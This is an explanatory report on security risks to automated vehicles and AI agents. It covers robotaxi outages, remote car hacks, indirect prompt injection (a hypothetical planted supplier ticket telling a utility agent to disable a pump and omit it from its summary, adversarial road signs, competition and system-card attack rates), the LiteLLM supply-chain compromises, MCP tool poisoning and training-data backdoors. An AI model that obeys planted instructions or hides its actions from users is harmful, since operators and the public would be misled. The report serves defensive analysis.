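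An update that addresses power cuts does not help with other problems. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had expected the storm, whereas an attacker would give no warning. The company said it had already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to an incident registry's entry, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

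### Wuhan, and the trouble with stopping

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, and police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. Most media accounts put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. One passenger told Wang (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*) that the car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road and that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. About half an hour after the car stopped, a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue".

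The only official explanation is a police notice that gave a system fault as the preliminary finding and said the investigation was continuing. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September, after service had partly resumed in Wuhan, that Baidu had still not published the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers, because so many stopped at the same time. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, published a hundred days after the outage, presents the same explanation as fact but names no source. Lost contact is the most likely explanation, but it would not show whether someone caused the outage deliberately, since an intruder can also cut a connection or crash a server.

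If a lost connection was the cause, the cars may have done what their designers intended. Engineers call the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue safely a *minimal risk condition*, and the simplest way to reach one is to stop. That is usually sensible for a single car on a quiet street, but a car stopped on an elevated expressway at night is an obstacle. Videos from Wuhan showed other vehicles running into the backs of some of the robotaxis, although police reported no injuries. A hundred stopped cars can also block the roads that rescuers need. Pulling over to the roadside would be safer, as Zhu said, but the car must then find a safe place without help from the servers it can no longer reach.

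Chinese officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard for automated driving in June 2026 and submitted it for approval. It would require a car to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance using its own onboard systems. American companies told Senator Markey's staff that their cars would typically pull over if they lost contact with remote assistance. The staff objected in their report that this assumes a car can get off the road unaided, when it may need help to do so.

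The outage also affected Baidu's competitors and seems to have held back the industry across China for roughly three months. According to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, so companies couldn't add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the halt, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. In July, Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that some cities had begun issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. Momenta, which is planning trials in Shenzhen, was one of the first companies to receive a permit, according to that report, carried by The Star as *China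 resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

### What an attacker could learn from these accidents

An attacker may be able to block a city's streets without controlling any of the cars, by making many cars' software uncertain at the same moment or by cutting the cars off from the people and servers they rely on. In the invented company, suppose an attacker disrupts the assistance centre's connections on an ordinary day, so that only five of the 20 staff can answer. Together they answer five requests a minute, and each car drives for two hours between requests, so they can keep 600 cars moving. The other 200 gradually come to a stop, though nothing is wrong with the cars or the roads.

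The accidents reveal much less about how an attacker could stop a fleet. San Francisco's cars stalled because a third of the city lost power, and an attacker who could cause that would have little reason to target robotaxis. Published accounts of Wuhan don't identify the component that failed or explain why about 100 cars stopped in traffic when the city may have had 1,000. An attacker would want to know whether the rest were parked, managed to pull over or never lost their connection. Waymo has also changed its software since the blackout, so an attacker can't assume that the same surge would stall its cars again.

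An attacker could also target the advice that remote assistants give the cars. Waymo says its assistants answer questions but never steer, and that the car can reject their suggestions. But a federal accident investigation described in the Markey report found that a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. An intruder using an assistant's account might likewise be able to cause a mistake by sending false information, though one incident isn't enough to estimate how often the car's own checks would fail. The possible harm also depends on what the account allows. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a special team in the United States can move a stopped Waymo car. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and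 drive it at up to 10 mph.

Markey's report also criticises Waymo, partly on security grounds, for having half its assistants overseas, but it documents no intrusion at those sites. It shows that the delay is longer for overseas assistants, typically 250 milliseconds each way compared with 150 for staff in the United States, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research concerned people steering a car from a distance, and an extra tenth of a second matters far less when a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no.

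### Breaking in from a distance

The well-known cases of people taking control of moving cars remotely have so far been demonstrations by researchers. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, working from miles away, cut the power of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway near St. Louis. The driver was a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the test. The Jeep's entertainment system had a mobile connection, and one of its services accepted commands from other devices on the same carrier's network without requiring a password. Through that service, Miller and Valasek reached a chip connected to the car's internal network and replaced its software with their own version, which could send messages to the engine, brakes and steering. Those parts acted on the messages because the internal network had no way of checking who had sent them.

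Miller and Valasek had only partial control of the car. For instance, they could disable the brakes only at low speed, and could turn the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse. But they could reach many cars, because every car with that system had the same vulnerability. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile carrier blocked the route through its network.

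More recent flaws have often been in carmakers' websites. In 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers found that they could register as a dealer on a Kia website, look up a car from its licence plate and make themselves its primary user. They could then locate, unlock or start the car. The whole process took about 30 seconds. A few months later, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a Subaru employees' site by resetting a worker's password. There they could do much the same to cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see a year of each car's location history. Both companies fixed the flaws before the researchers published them.

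In these website attacks, the carmaker's server sends a genuine command and the car accepts it as it should, so the attacker doesn't need false signals or hostile code in the car. Neither flaw gave the researchers control of steering or brakes, because the websites had no such function. A robotaxi company's servers can also control where a car goes and when it stops, so a similar flaw there could be worse. This is an inference, since nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a robotaxi fleet.

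Sometimes the manufacturer has remote access to a vehicle. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, examined the connections of two electric buses, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't interfere. Yutong could update its bus's software and diagnose faults over the mobile network, and this access extended to the system controlling the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but reported no sign that Yutong had misused its access. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates remotely.

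Many modern vehicles share the capability found in the test. Any manufacturer that can rewrite a vehicle's software over the air can probably disable it, wherever the company is based. European governments see Chinese suppliers differently because Beijing might order them to use that access in a crisis. Ruter's engineers could disconnect the bus by removing its SIM card, but this would also stop remote updates, including security fixes. The buses also have human drivers, who could at least steer a failing vehicle to the kerb.

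### What the rules require

Two United Nations regulations deal with these risks in new vehicles. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a system to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer must identify the risks to each type of vehicle, including risks from the servers the vehicle connects to, test the protections against them, and keep watching for attacks after the vehicles are sold. An approval authority audits this system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. UN Regulation 156 sets similar requirements for software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering and keep track of which software each vehicle has. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to its earlier version or enter a safe state.

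Both regulations took effect in January 2021. The European Union has required them for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States isn't part of the agreement behind them and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. An auditor can establish that a carmaker looks for weaknesses in its servers, but can't guarantee that it has found them all. The regulations apply to manufacturers, so they don't set how many assistants a robotaxi operator must have on duty in a blackout.

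To address the problem, the US Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that bans automated driving software, and the systems that connect a car to outside networks, from companies with ties to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, which began reaching showrooms in 2026, and the ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030. From model year 2027, a carmaker under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new connected cars containing the covered technology in the United States, even if it builds them there.

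The rule removes one way for a foreign government to reach American cars, but it would not have stopped the Jeep, Kia or Subaru researchers, who exploited ordinary security mistakes. It also applies only to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds. A city bus like the one Ruter tested weighs far more, and the department left heavy vehicles for a separate rule.

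## How can an AI system be hijacked through what it reads?

An attacker may be able to misdirect an AI agent without breaking into any system, by planting text in something it reads, such as a supplier's message, a web page or a road sign. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*, because the text reaches the model through material it is processing for someone else, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types to the model. The best recent models resist nearly all of the known indirect attacks, but an attacker who can practise on the same task still often succeeds.

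### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From that sequence it calculates how probable each possible next token is:

*P(next token | operator's rules, user's request, outside text, answer so far)*

The model adds one token at a time, calculating each from the text before it. All of that text is of the same kind, including the operator's rules and any planted instruction. Developers put markers around the rules and train the model to give them priority, but the markers are also part of the text. Training makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction but doesn't rule it out.

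Attackers can hijack an AI system by forging parts of its context. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes successful attacks that imitated the markers around the operator's rules. Others imitated the model's private reasoning, as if it had already considered and approved the request, or included false signs that a new session had started under different rules.

An agent's job often requires acting on outside text, so an operator can't always solve the problem by telling the model to ignore any instructions that text contains. For example, a supplier's request to replace a seal by Friday is both information and an instruction, and a maintenance agent should do something about it. The model has to judge whether the sender has the authority to make the request, and an attacker can fake the signs of that authority in the text.

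Because agents keep memories, planted text can take effect weeks after an agent reads it, as Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu cites an experiment called MINJA in which attackers put false records into an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with a 98.2% success rate. The harm can also come from a series of actions that are each permitted, which is hard to catch with a filter that checks one action at a time.

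### A supplier's ticket

Suppose a water utility has an agent that reads suppliers' tickets, looks up equipment records and issues work orders to repair crews. An attacker has stolen the password to one supplier's account. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on agents into stages, and the attack on this utility would go through them as follows.

The attacker submits a ticket about a late delivery of pump seals and includes a passage with instructions for the agent to have the standby pump taken out of service the next day and to leave this out of its daily summary. When the agent opens the ticket on its morning round, the passage enters the model's input alongside the operator's rules. The model may treat the passage as part of its task and output a request to the work-order tool, with the correct pump number from the equipment records. The software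 around the model confirms that the agent is allowed to issue work orders and sends the order. The agent may also save a note that the pump is out for supplier maintenance, which it will later treat as fact.

How much harm the passage does depends on the agent's permissions:

| What the agent can do | What the planted passage can cause |
|---|---|
| Read tickets and summarise them | A misleading summary |
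| Draft work orders | A wrong order that waits for a supervisor |
| Issue work orders | A crew disconnects the standby pump |
| Control the pumps | The pump shuts down with no crew involved |

The model makes the same mistake in every row of this example, but it takes a wrong action, rather than just writing a wrong sentence, only when it has permission to issue orders. The attacker never touches the utility's network, and the logs look normal, as they did for the hijacked procurement agent. Approval steps and narrower permissions can limit the damage, but they don't stop the model from treating the ticket as true.

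### Signs that give orders

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text, so an attacker can also reach it through a camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed printed signs to mislead such models when they control drones and cars. The signs use words that people can read, unlike the stickers described earlier, whose patterns mean nothing to a person. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English.

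The team designed each sign in two stages. First, a language model proposed short phrases, tried them on the target model and used the results to propose better ones. Then an optimiser tested combinations of phrase and colour, focusing each new round of tests around the most successful ones. Each sign had to work on many images of a scene, since an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will record. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but must know the operator's instructions to the model and be able to test signs on it beforehand.

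Wording mattered most, though colour could also make a large difference. In the drone-landing task against OpenAI's GPT-4o, poor wording in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time. Optimised wording in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time, and optimising both raised the success rate to 73%.

The three main tasks were choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing, finding a particular police car from the air and deciding what a car should do next. The landing and search scenes came from simulators. For the driving scenes, the team digitally added the signs to real photographs from a public dataset. The table shows how often the model chose what the attacker wanted on images the team had not used to design the signs. InternVL is a smaller open model that can run on a vehicle's own hardware.

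| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

The paper gives attack success rates of 81.8% for driving, 72.8% for landing and up to 95.5% for tracking, but UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives 68.1% for landing. The rates without a sign matter more for interpreting the results. InternVL made the attacker's choice in a third of the driving scenes without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made that choice without a sign and was much easier to mislead, which the team attributes to its better ability to read text.

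The researchers also put printed signs in front of a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to go ahead for 4% of the camera images. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other robot and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the other robot and 42% with a sign beside the route. In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

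These are strong results for a small car in a corridor, but both models date from 2024 and neither had special training for driving. The attack can only affect vehicles in which a language model influences the driving. A conventional object detector, like those in Apollo and Autoware, sorts objects into fixed categories and can't follow instructions written on a poster. Burbano and colleagues name only research driving systems, such as DriveLM, but they note that some commercial drone controllers can run off-the-shelf models.

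Some cars on public roads use vision-language models. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto began putting one in customers' cars in 2024. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its driving software includes one, trained using Google's Gemini, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A separate component of Waymo's software, which combines camera, laser and radar data, also informs the car's path, so a sign that misled the model might not change how the car drives. The CHAI team did not test either company's cars.

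### What the competitions measured

The largest body of evidence on agents comes from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Zou and colleagues describe one held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 leading models to break their operators' rules in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and health care. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour, although some, notably Anthropic's Claude models, failed much less often than others.

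Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was wider when the goal was a forbidden action: 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. This is bad news for agents that read outside documents, because strangers can use the more effective type of attack.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. One try per behaviour made the models misbehave on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten tries raised this to nearly 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on the two models that had not been in the competition. Because attacks transfer this well, the same attack may defeat both an operator's main model and its backup.

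*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to indirect attacks. Participants usually had to hide the hijacking from the user as well. In one scenario, an assistant checks a person's inbox for urgent messages. A planted email gets it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the person misses the deadline.

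The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate was close to the 3.4% recorded in 2025, but this doesn't show that models had stopped improving, because the two competitions used different tasks and the second usually required concealment.

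Attacks that had beaten the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were the most likely to work on other models. The 44 successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in the organisers' test set worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model in the competition. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which persuaded models that they were in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker could reuse such a template against many infrastructure operators.

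Participants had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They could see the conversation that came before their text, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The attacker of the water utility would have to find out the pump's number and the agent's tools, or write a passage that works without that information. A supplier's employee might know both, though.

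### The newest models

By September 2026, the best models resisted known attacks far better. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had carried over well between models in its competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one try per scenario and 1.0% of the time with 15 tries. With 15 tries, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

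A fixed set of attacks favours the defender, because a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from earlier attempts. The newest version of Shade trained on the same 40 coding tasks it was tested on, and made 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.9% against Claude Opus 5. Detectors that look for planted instructions in incoming text reduced these rates to 12.8% and 18.2%. Even with these detectors, Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

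The failures of Fable 5.1 result from a different safeguard, a filter that passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter passed on about 64% of requests in this test, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 itself resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests that it answered. This result may overstate its resistance, because the filter removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and these may have contained the stronger attacks. Either way, a company using the product gets both models, so a safeguard that protects outsiders from misuse has left the company more exposed to hijacking.

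An earlier, weaker version of Shade shows why an average rate can mislead an operator. It succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5. If every attempt had that same chance, 200 tries would break a task more than 99% of the time:

*1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.996*

Shade broke 27 of the 40 tasks and never succeeded on the other 13. Some tasks are evidently much easier to attack than others, so a utility can't tell from the average how vulnerable its own tasks are.

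The results also vary by setting. When agents used a computer through its screen, the adaptive attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. The maintenance agent is closer to the tool-use setting. Fable 5.1 resisted all the known attacks in that setting, but the system card doesn't include an adaptive test of it.

OpenAI's results show the same gap between direct and indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company's automated attacker beat GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time with direct attacks in August 2026, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. These rates come from OpenAI's own test environments, so they can't be ranked against Anthropic's. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including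 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, and the model makers have a commercial interest in low attack success rates.

### When a person makes the decision

Experiments show how strong automation bias can be. In a 1999 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges, which were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and it was usually right.

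When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When its advice was wrong, users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire that the other instruments didn't support. The great majority shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

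A hijacked adviser could cause either kind of error. It could recommend disconnecting the standby pump, or leave a real fault out of its summary, as the email assistant did with the deadline. The rates from these experiments don't transfer directly to a control room, where staff know their equipment and have more time. But the aids in the experiments simply made mistakes, while an attacker can choose one that looks reasonable and have the agent justify it.

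### Can anyone fix it?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It compared the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, since they only predict the next token from everything before it. The centre therefore recommends assuming that outsiders can always confuse a model, and limiting what the model can do. If an operator can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

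OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. But in 2026 the outlet suggested that Opus 5 might have solved it for web browsing, after no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's September tests partly support that suggestion. Opus 5, with its full safeguards, again resisted every browser attack, but those attacks had been developed against an older model. Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker adapts to the task, as Shade's 90.9% success rate in coding without the detectors shows. Anthropic wrote of an earlier browser agent that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

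An agent that can sometimes be fooled can be acceptable for sorting invoices under supervision, since companies also employ people who sometimes fall for scams. The comparison with employees is weaker when thousands of copies of one model read the same message, because a text that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the rest, while employees differ in what they fall for. Even so, Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks and found that they don't always work twice on the same model.

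The most promising response is to accept the centre's argument about models and change the system around them. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs in which outside text can't influence which actions an agent takes. For example, the water utility could use ordinary software to extract the part number and delivery date from each ticket and discard the rest. Someone using the supplier's account could still send a false date, but the agent would never read the passage about the pump.

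Defending against malicious signs is harder on a public road. Burbano and colleagues point out that driverless cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic using handheld signs. A car that ignored all written instructions would be safe from a malicious poster, but it might also drive past a worker holding a stop sign. Requiring signs to prove who issued them would work in a closed setting such as a home, where the owner can list everyone allowed to give orders, but a car on a public road has to decide whether to obey strangers.

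## How do attackers get in through AI software suppliers?

An attacker can also tamper with an AI system before its operator installs it, by compromising a company or project that supplies one of its parts. In the best-documented cases, attackers used ordinary malware to steal passwords and access keys. Backdoors hidden in a model's weights work in experiments, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used one in a real attack.

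### What an operator inherits

Few operators build their own AI. A water utility that wants a maintenance agent will typically rent or download a model, connect it with free software packages and add tools that strangers wrote. Each layer gives an attacker different options:

| Layer | What it is | What an attacker who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Text that a model learns from or looks up | Plant false information or a backdoor |
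| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | Make the model misbehave when a trigger appears |
| Software packages | Code that runs the model and connects it to other systems | Run any program the AI software has permission to run, and steal its keys |
| Skills | Add-on instructions and code that an agent loads for a task | Redirect the agent or run code on its machine |
| Tool servers | Programs that offer an agent tools, such as a database search | Put instructions into the agent's input |
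| Cloud services | Rented computers and hosted models | Read requests, change answers or cut off the service |

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating these as one problem. An agent that leaks a file might have a backdoored model, a false record in its memory or malware in a package, and its logs could look the same in each case. The remedies differ, because replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious skill. Where a model runs also limits the harm it can do. A model on a machine with no outside connection, like the assistant at the two gas plants, can't send secrets out, even if its weights are malicious.

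### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a free gateway, a program that lets an application use models from many companies through one interface. It often holds the access keys for all of those models. Programmers and automated systems download it about 3.4 million times a day, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

The attack began with a different product, Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that many software teams run automatically on their code. In late February 2026 an intruder, apparently a bot, exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's project and stole an access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1 but didn't cancel all the old ones at the same time. The company later conceded that an attacker could have used a surviving token to steal the new credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised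 in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used this access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on one of Trivy's add-ons to malicious code. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) explains that the code searched each machine for secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the job appeared to finish as usual.

LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its software, ran the scanner Trivy without specifying which version to use. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists two other mistakes: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials. As a result, Trivy, which only needed to read code, could also read the token for publishing on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

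At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, followed 13 minutes later by a second, 1.82.8. The harmful code in the first ran only if a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. The second added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the code ran even on machines where nobody used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Some people got LiteLLM without choosing it, because other AI software they installed depended on it.

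A bug led to the attack's discovery. The startup file launched another copy of Python, which read the same file and launched another, until the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, crashed. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the timeline from the security company Integrity360 (2026), which puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, about half an hour after the block. LiteLLM advises users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, which covers both accounts.

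The link between Trivy and LiteLLM is well supported but not fully proven by public evidence. LiteLLM and the group that maintains Python's packaging tools both describe a token that leaked through Trivy. But investigators haven't published the record of the job in which the token was stolen, or evidence tying the token to the uploads.

### Who counted 2,500 organizations?

The security company CloudSEK published the best-known figures in August: more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines. It based them on files the attackers had captured, which it obtained through confidential sources. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the 434,000 are captured files and theft events, not separate pipelines, and that neither figure is a count of victims. One pipeline can produce many files because it runs again each time a programmer changes the code. CloudSEK still calls the 434,000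 "pipelines" in its own timeline.

A second company, Hudson Rock, counted 433,909 files and 2,488 business domains in a 153-gigabyte archive, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. These totals are so close to the first company's that both probably examined the same stolen collection. If so, the counts confirm the collection's size but not how many organizations were harmed.

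SOCRadar examined records from 2,188 organizations and found that 2,085 (95%) had data in the collection from before March 24, when the malicious LiteLLM versions first appeared. The earliest record is from March 19, 22 minutes after the attackers redirected Trivy's labels. The 40-minute window still applies to the LiteLLM releases on PyPI, but the thefts lasted about five days, and most of the listed organizations were first exposed through Trivy. Only 103 organizations have no record from before March 24. LiteLLM could still have affected more than 103, because some organizations may have been hit through both tools, and the collection, which consists of files from build pipelines, may miss laptops.

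SOCRadar also suggests that a package this popular would have had "hundreds of thousands" of automated installations in 40 minutes. But 3.4 million downloads a day averages out to about 94,000 every 40 minutes, and many of those would have been older versions that users had specified in advance.

The list includes infrastructure companies such as Fortum (power), Deutsche Bahn (rail) and Vodafone (telecoms). A high-confidence match means a captured file probably came from the organization's systems, not that anyone used its contents. SOCRadar's record for Volkswagen, for example, shows 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets.

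Some victims have confirmed harm. The recruiting company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. The software-security company Checkmarx said attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to get into its code repositories. The European Union's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack let intruders break into a European Commission cloud account and steal about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. None of these cases involved control of physical equipment, but attackers may still be able to use a stolen cloud key months later if its owner hasn't replaced it.

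### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March, but attackers compromised it again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key. On October 10 an attacker used it to enter an experimental platform where AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The agents needed only limited access, but the platform held a token, belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, that gave control over every repository.

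The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. Publishing normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up releases. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release on October 21 and another to approve it.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware again used Python's startup process to steal credentials. Users downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz cited in Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within four and a half hours of the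 upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. This fits a crime in which thieves run AI services on other people's accounts and leave the account holders with the bill. By late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

### Skills and tool servers

Add-ons for agents can carry malware too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, examined 98,380 skills from two public collections and confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630. Some stole credentials, while others contained instructions that changed the agent's decisions. One actor accounted for just over half of the malicious skills, mostly by imitating known brands. The collections removed nearly all of the malicious skills within a month of the researchers' reports. The figure of 157 includes only skills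 whose harmful behaviour the team could confirm, and it doesn't show how many people installed them.

A malicious tool server can mislead an agent without running malware on the operator's machine. Many agents connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Each server sends the agent a description of every tool it offers, and the agent's software passes this text to the model. A malicious server can include instructions in a description, such as an order to send a private file somewhere before using another tool. This is a form of indirect prompt injection. The text arrives before the agent has opened any documents, and the instructions can affect tasks that never use the malicious tool.

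Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often agents follow malicious instructions planted in tool descriptions. They connected each agent to an honest server with five working tools and a malicious server with poisoned descriptions. They put a secret in the agent's files, gave the agent a harmless task and recorded whether it tried to send data to an address they controlled or otherwise carried out the planted instruction. They tested 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 setups, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven of the setups were agent frameworks (software for building agents), and one was a direct connection to a model.

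The attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 tests that produced a result. In 255 cases, the researchers confirmed that the secret itself had reached their address. The count of 255 understates the risk, because in many tests the agent called a fake tool that recorded the request but didn't send anything.

The choice of model affected the success rate far more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 setups fell between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions for hostile instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate of 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which happened to block some of the attacks. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still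 followed its instructions.

The team also tried an automatic scanner that looks for suspicious wording. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. An operator could use such a scanner as a first filter, but it would miss more than half of the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

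### Poisoned data and backdoored weights

Attackers can compromise a model by planting text in its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by random text. With 250 of these documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents.

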